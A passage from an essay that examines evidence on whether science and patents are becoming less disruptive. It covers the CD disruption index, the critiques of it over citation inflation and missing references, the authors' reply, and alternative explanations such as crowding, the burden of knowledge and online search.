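Some economists also dispute the choice of units. The OECD gives the example of crop yields, where constant research effort produced constant absolute gains. A gain of two bushels an acre is 4% when the yield is 50 bushels and 2% when it is 100. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has halved, although each researcher adds as many bushels as before. Twenty doublings over forty years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Their measure suits questions about living standards, which economists usually describe in percentages, but it doesn't show that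 scientists make fewer discoveries.

### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations instead of economic growth. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and asked whether later authors who cite a piece of work still cite the sources it drew on. If they don't, the work may have made its sources obsolete. The disruption index is

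CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication. The index runs from −1, when all of these later papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when none of them cite any of the references.

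Suppose that 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If the number that cite only the references rises to 120, the index falls to 40/200, or 0.2, although citations to the paper itself have not changed.

Two important papers by Nobel laureates show what the index should capture. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced earlier models and scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure made the theorems behind the method more useful and scores −0.22.

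The average score fell almost to zero in every field:

| | First year | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 |

The ratio of distinct words to total words in paper titles also fell, and verbs such as "improve" and "use" increasingly replaced verbs such as "produce" and "determine."

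But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. If a field published 100 such papers a year when it produced 10,000 in all, and still publishes 100 now that it produces 100,000, their share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. It now takes many more papers and people to produce the same number of breakthroughs, which resembles Bloom and colleagues' result. This is a slowdown if we measure breakthroughs per paper or per researcher, but not if we measure breakthroughs per year.

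### Longer reference lists

The index may fall for reasons that have nothing to do with innovation. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) argues that longer reference lists push the index towards zero by raising n_k. If the paper in the example above had also cited one classic that 5,000 later papers cite, n_k would be 5,020 and the index would be 40/5,100, or less than 0.01.

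Petersen and colleagues tested this by simulating a growing scientific literature whose papers did not become more or less innovative. The index fell about as much as in the real data when reference lists kept growing, and the fall reversed when the lists stopped growing. They also compared 18,644 articles from the journal *PNAS*, some of which appeared in a longer, online-only format with 39% more references on average. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference.

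Search engines probably affect the index in the same way. Petersen and colleagues mention that web links make it easier to find and cite earlier work. A scientist who follows a link from a paper to one of its sources and cites both moves from n_i to n_j. If ten of the 60 authors in the example did so, the index would fall from 0.4 to (50 − 30)/100, or 0.2. The paper would be rated less disruptive because those ten had read more carefully than before.

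Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references, citations and authors. They found a negligible trend, with a slight rise after 2008. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of studies by Park's team, objects that the period starts after the steepest fall, and that the analysis leaves out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, some of which might be very disruptive. The late start is a problem for studying the long-run decline, but the period suits the question about search, because most scientists began to search online in those years. The adjusted index hardly moved over that time. However, the adjustment for references would also hide any real harm that search did by leading scientists to cite more of the same work.

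### Papers with missing references

A paper with no recorded references has an n_j and n_k of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 in the data. A fault in the plotting software left them out of Park and colleagues' graphs of the score distribution, but the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

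Older records are more often incomplete, so better record-keeping can look like a decline in disruption. Suppose 10% of one year's papers lack recorded references and score 1 for disruption, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.118. If only 2% of a later year's papers lack recorded references, the overall average falls by two-thirds, to about 0.04, even though the other papers still average 0.02. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank.

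In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk reply that much of the critics' analysis used another database, SciSciNet, which has about three times as many items without references. About a fifth of the items that they could check were not research but editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other material, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references to record. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded there.

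Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, on their own data. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the fall for papers to the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

The remaining fall of 0.082 for papers, though, is only about a fifth of the original fall in the raw index, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. For patents, the remaining fall of 0.155 is about half of the original. Missing records do not account for all of the difference, because the model also adjusts for longer reference lists and other changes. Most of the steep decline in the 2023 study probably came from flaws in the data and changing citation habits, but a smaller decline seems to remain.

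*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique now has a milder title, in which the faults "can partially drive" the decline. In a statement from the VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, team leader Vincent Ginis says the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, calls the remaining decline large. *The Economist* reports that the two sides also disagree about the Web of Science data. Holst's team says it reconstructed the original dataset and reached the same conclusion, but Funk says the reconstruction was faulty.

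Macher and colleagues, whom Petersen and colleagues cite, found that the patent data omit references to patents from before the dataset begins. This makes the earliest patents in the dataset look more disruptive than they were. Restoring the references greatly reduced the measured decline in disruptiveness.

### Other measures of disruption

Averaging over papers gives a paper with two citations the same weight as one with a thousand. *Is Disruption Decreasing, or Is It Accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023) instead weights each paper by its citations. The weighted index has been close to zero since about 1970 and has risen modestly since 2000. They also note that the share of unique words falls in any growing body of text, because common words keep recurring, so the falling share in paper titles is weak evidence of a decline.

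*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, so they are judging the literature on their own finding. Most of the studies use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so they can share its faults. The studies that don't use citations are more informative. One used the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

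Search engines cannot have made woodblock prints less disruptive. A decline there suggests that styles and fields often become less disruptive as they mature. The exceptions fit this explanation, since disruption rose in AI research after 2014 and in fetal surgery. (In the woodblock study, disruption held steady within individual schools of artists, so even this pattern depends on how one draws the boundaries.)

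The index also faces a more basic objection. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) questions the assumption that a paper is more original if later authors cite it without its references. Those authors may leave out the references because they are short of space or have not read them. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the index treats every citation as an intellectual debt, although many are not. The more of these there are, the less we can learn about ideas from the index.

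### Causes that began before online search

The timing of whatever remains of the decline counts against search engines as the cause. The index for papers fell most steeply between 1945 and 1970, when scientists found papers through printed indexes, library shelves and colleagues. The index for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005, as Google was spreading.

One older cause is the burden of knowledge, Benjamin Jones's argument that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Jones, whose work Bloom and colleagues summarise, found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age and working in larger teams. A search engine can help a reader find a paper on quantum chemistry faster, but the reader still needs years of training to understand it. Park and colleagues found mixed evidence for the argument, since papers were more disruptive in fields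 with a larger stock of earlier work, but patents were less so.

Crowding may also help explain the fall. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Evans also wrote the 2008 paper on online journals. They argue that readers with too many new papers to judge fall back on well-known ones, and that authors then tie their work to those papers so that reviewers will recognise it. New ideas also compete with one another, so few get enough attention to spread through a field.

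The figures below are their estimates for fields of different sizes:

| Papers published in a field per year | Share with a disruption index above zero | Similarity of the 50 most cited papers from one year to the next (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 27% | |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.74 |

In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

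Citation inflation is a weaker objection here than to Park and colleagues' averages, because the sign of the index depends only on n_i and n_j. A larger n_k cannot turn a disruptive paper into a consolidating one. Longer reference lists could still raise n_j, and missing references could make papers from small, early fields look disruptive.

Chu and Evans found some of these differences among papers from the same year, 1980. In larger fields, a new paper was less likely ever to join the most cited 0.1%. Those that did took a median of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Scientists in large and small fields had much the same tools, and few had online search, so crowding can slow new ideas without online search. But Chu and Evans cannot rule out that a field's age matters more than its size. They write in *Supplementary Information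 for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may explore many directions until it settles on a fruitful set of papers, and its success may then make it grow.

The growth of the literature may also explain why scientists have cited increasingly older work since the mid-1960s. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of citation with no search engine. In it, 80% of each new paper's references go to papers that others have already cited, in proportion to their citations, and 20% go to uncited papers from the previous two years. When the number of papers grows faster, citations concentrate more and the list of leading papers changes less, because the new papers split a limited amount of attention. In the real data, the papers that together received 80% of citations were almost five years older on average in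 2019 than in 1980.

Incentives could have a similar effect. Universities often reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects that build on accepted work. Li, Tessone and Zeng found that more productive scientists tend to publish less disruptive papers. These incentives may also lower the index by encouraging scientists to split one result into two papers. The second paper will cite the first, and later papers that cite both will lower the second paper's index.

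Scientists may have made the easier discoveries first. Park and colleagues doubt this, because fields would probably run out of easy ideas at different times, and their index fell in all fields at once. This argument is weaker if faults in the data caused much of the shared fall. Chips are better evidence that ideas get harder to find. Engineers kept the same goal for decades and needed 18 times as many people to keep up the pace, and trouble finding papers seems unlikely to have been what held them back. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth in effort may have caused much of the fall in productivity by using up the available ideas sooner.

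### Could search have made it worse?

Erin Leahey, who co-wrote the 2023 study, has suggested that search may contribute to the fall. In Advanced Science News' *With fewer disruptive studies, is science becoming an echo chamber?* (2023), she recalls browsing whole sections of the library as a student. She says researchers now rely on feeds from search engines, and "maybe we are being slightly steered" towards work in their own niche. She gives no data on search tools.

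Some of Park and colleagues' results fit her idea. The most cited 1% of papers took a growing share of citations, scientists cited themselves more, and papers that cited a narrower range of work tended to be less disruptive. But crowding could also explain these trends, and they partly conflict with the studies that found citations spreading out until about 2005. Houssard and colleagues note that a slowly rising share of new papers' references goes to work that others have already cited, and say that Google Scholar may play a part. Their model holds that share constant, so it can't measure the effect, which they call largely unknown.

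The evidence from China points the other way, since both inventors and companies there explored less after losing Google.

Search could still have added something to the decline after about 2000. Telling it apart from the older causes would take comparisons like these:

| Other cause | Evidence for that cause | Evidence for search |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Training lengthens most in fields with the most to learn | Narrower work soon after a new tool arrives, with training unchanged |
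| Crowded fields | Large fields differ from small ones that use the same tools | Fields of equal size diverge when only one adopts a tool |
| Publication incentives | Work changes after a university stops rewarding the number of papers | Work changes with the tool while the rules stay the same |
| Ageing references | References stop ageing when growth in papers slows | References age faster when a tool starts ranking by citations |
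| Easier ideas used up | More failed tests per success, even among teams that know the literature | More repeated tests of things that other teams have already published |
| Longer reference lists | The index falls only where journals relax their limits on references | The index falls where limits are fixed and a tool changes which papers people cite |

Several of these comparisons would need records of who used which search engine and when, and publishers and search companies hold most of those.

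### Apparent speed-ups

The same care applies to rising output. If a field publishes more papers after a search engine arrives, we should first subtract the growth in the number of researchers, which averaged 4.3% a year in Bloom and colleagues' data. At that rate, output rises by more than half in ten years even if no one becomes more productive.

Counting papers per scientist removes this effect but lets in another, because teams have grown. Suppose 1,000 scientists publish 1,000 papers a year with two authors each, and ten years later 1,500 scientists publish 1,500 papers with four authors each:

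| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Papers bearing each scientist's name | 2 | 4 | +100% |
| Papers divided by scientists | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A tool that arrived in between would seem to have doubled output by the middle measure. Giving each author an equal share of a paper, as the study of Chinese economists did, avoids this problem. It also lets researchers test whether a search tool raised output or only made collaboration easier, since better search should also raise the output of scientists who work alone.

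Easier writing is a newer cause, and the especially large gains among scientists in Asia who write with language models are evidence of this. A further test is to count the experiments behind each paper, which should hold steady or fall if writing is the cause. If search is the cause, scientists should repeat less published work and use more sources that were new to them.

Easy access to data can also produce a surge of papers. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, describe a very rapid increase over three years in papers that analyse open health datasets, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. An author can take a large public survey, pick a disease and a blood measurement, and publish whatever correlation turns up. If we measured discoveries by counting papers, we would include all of these, even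 though other scientists have to spend time finding out which are wrong.
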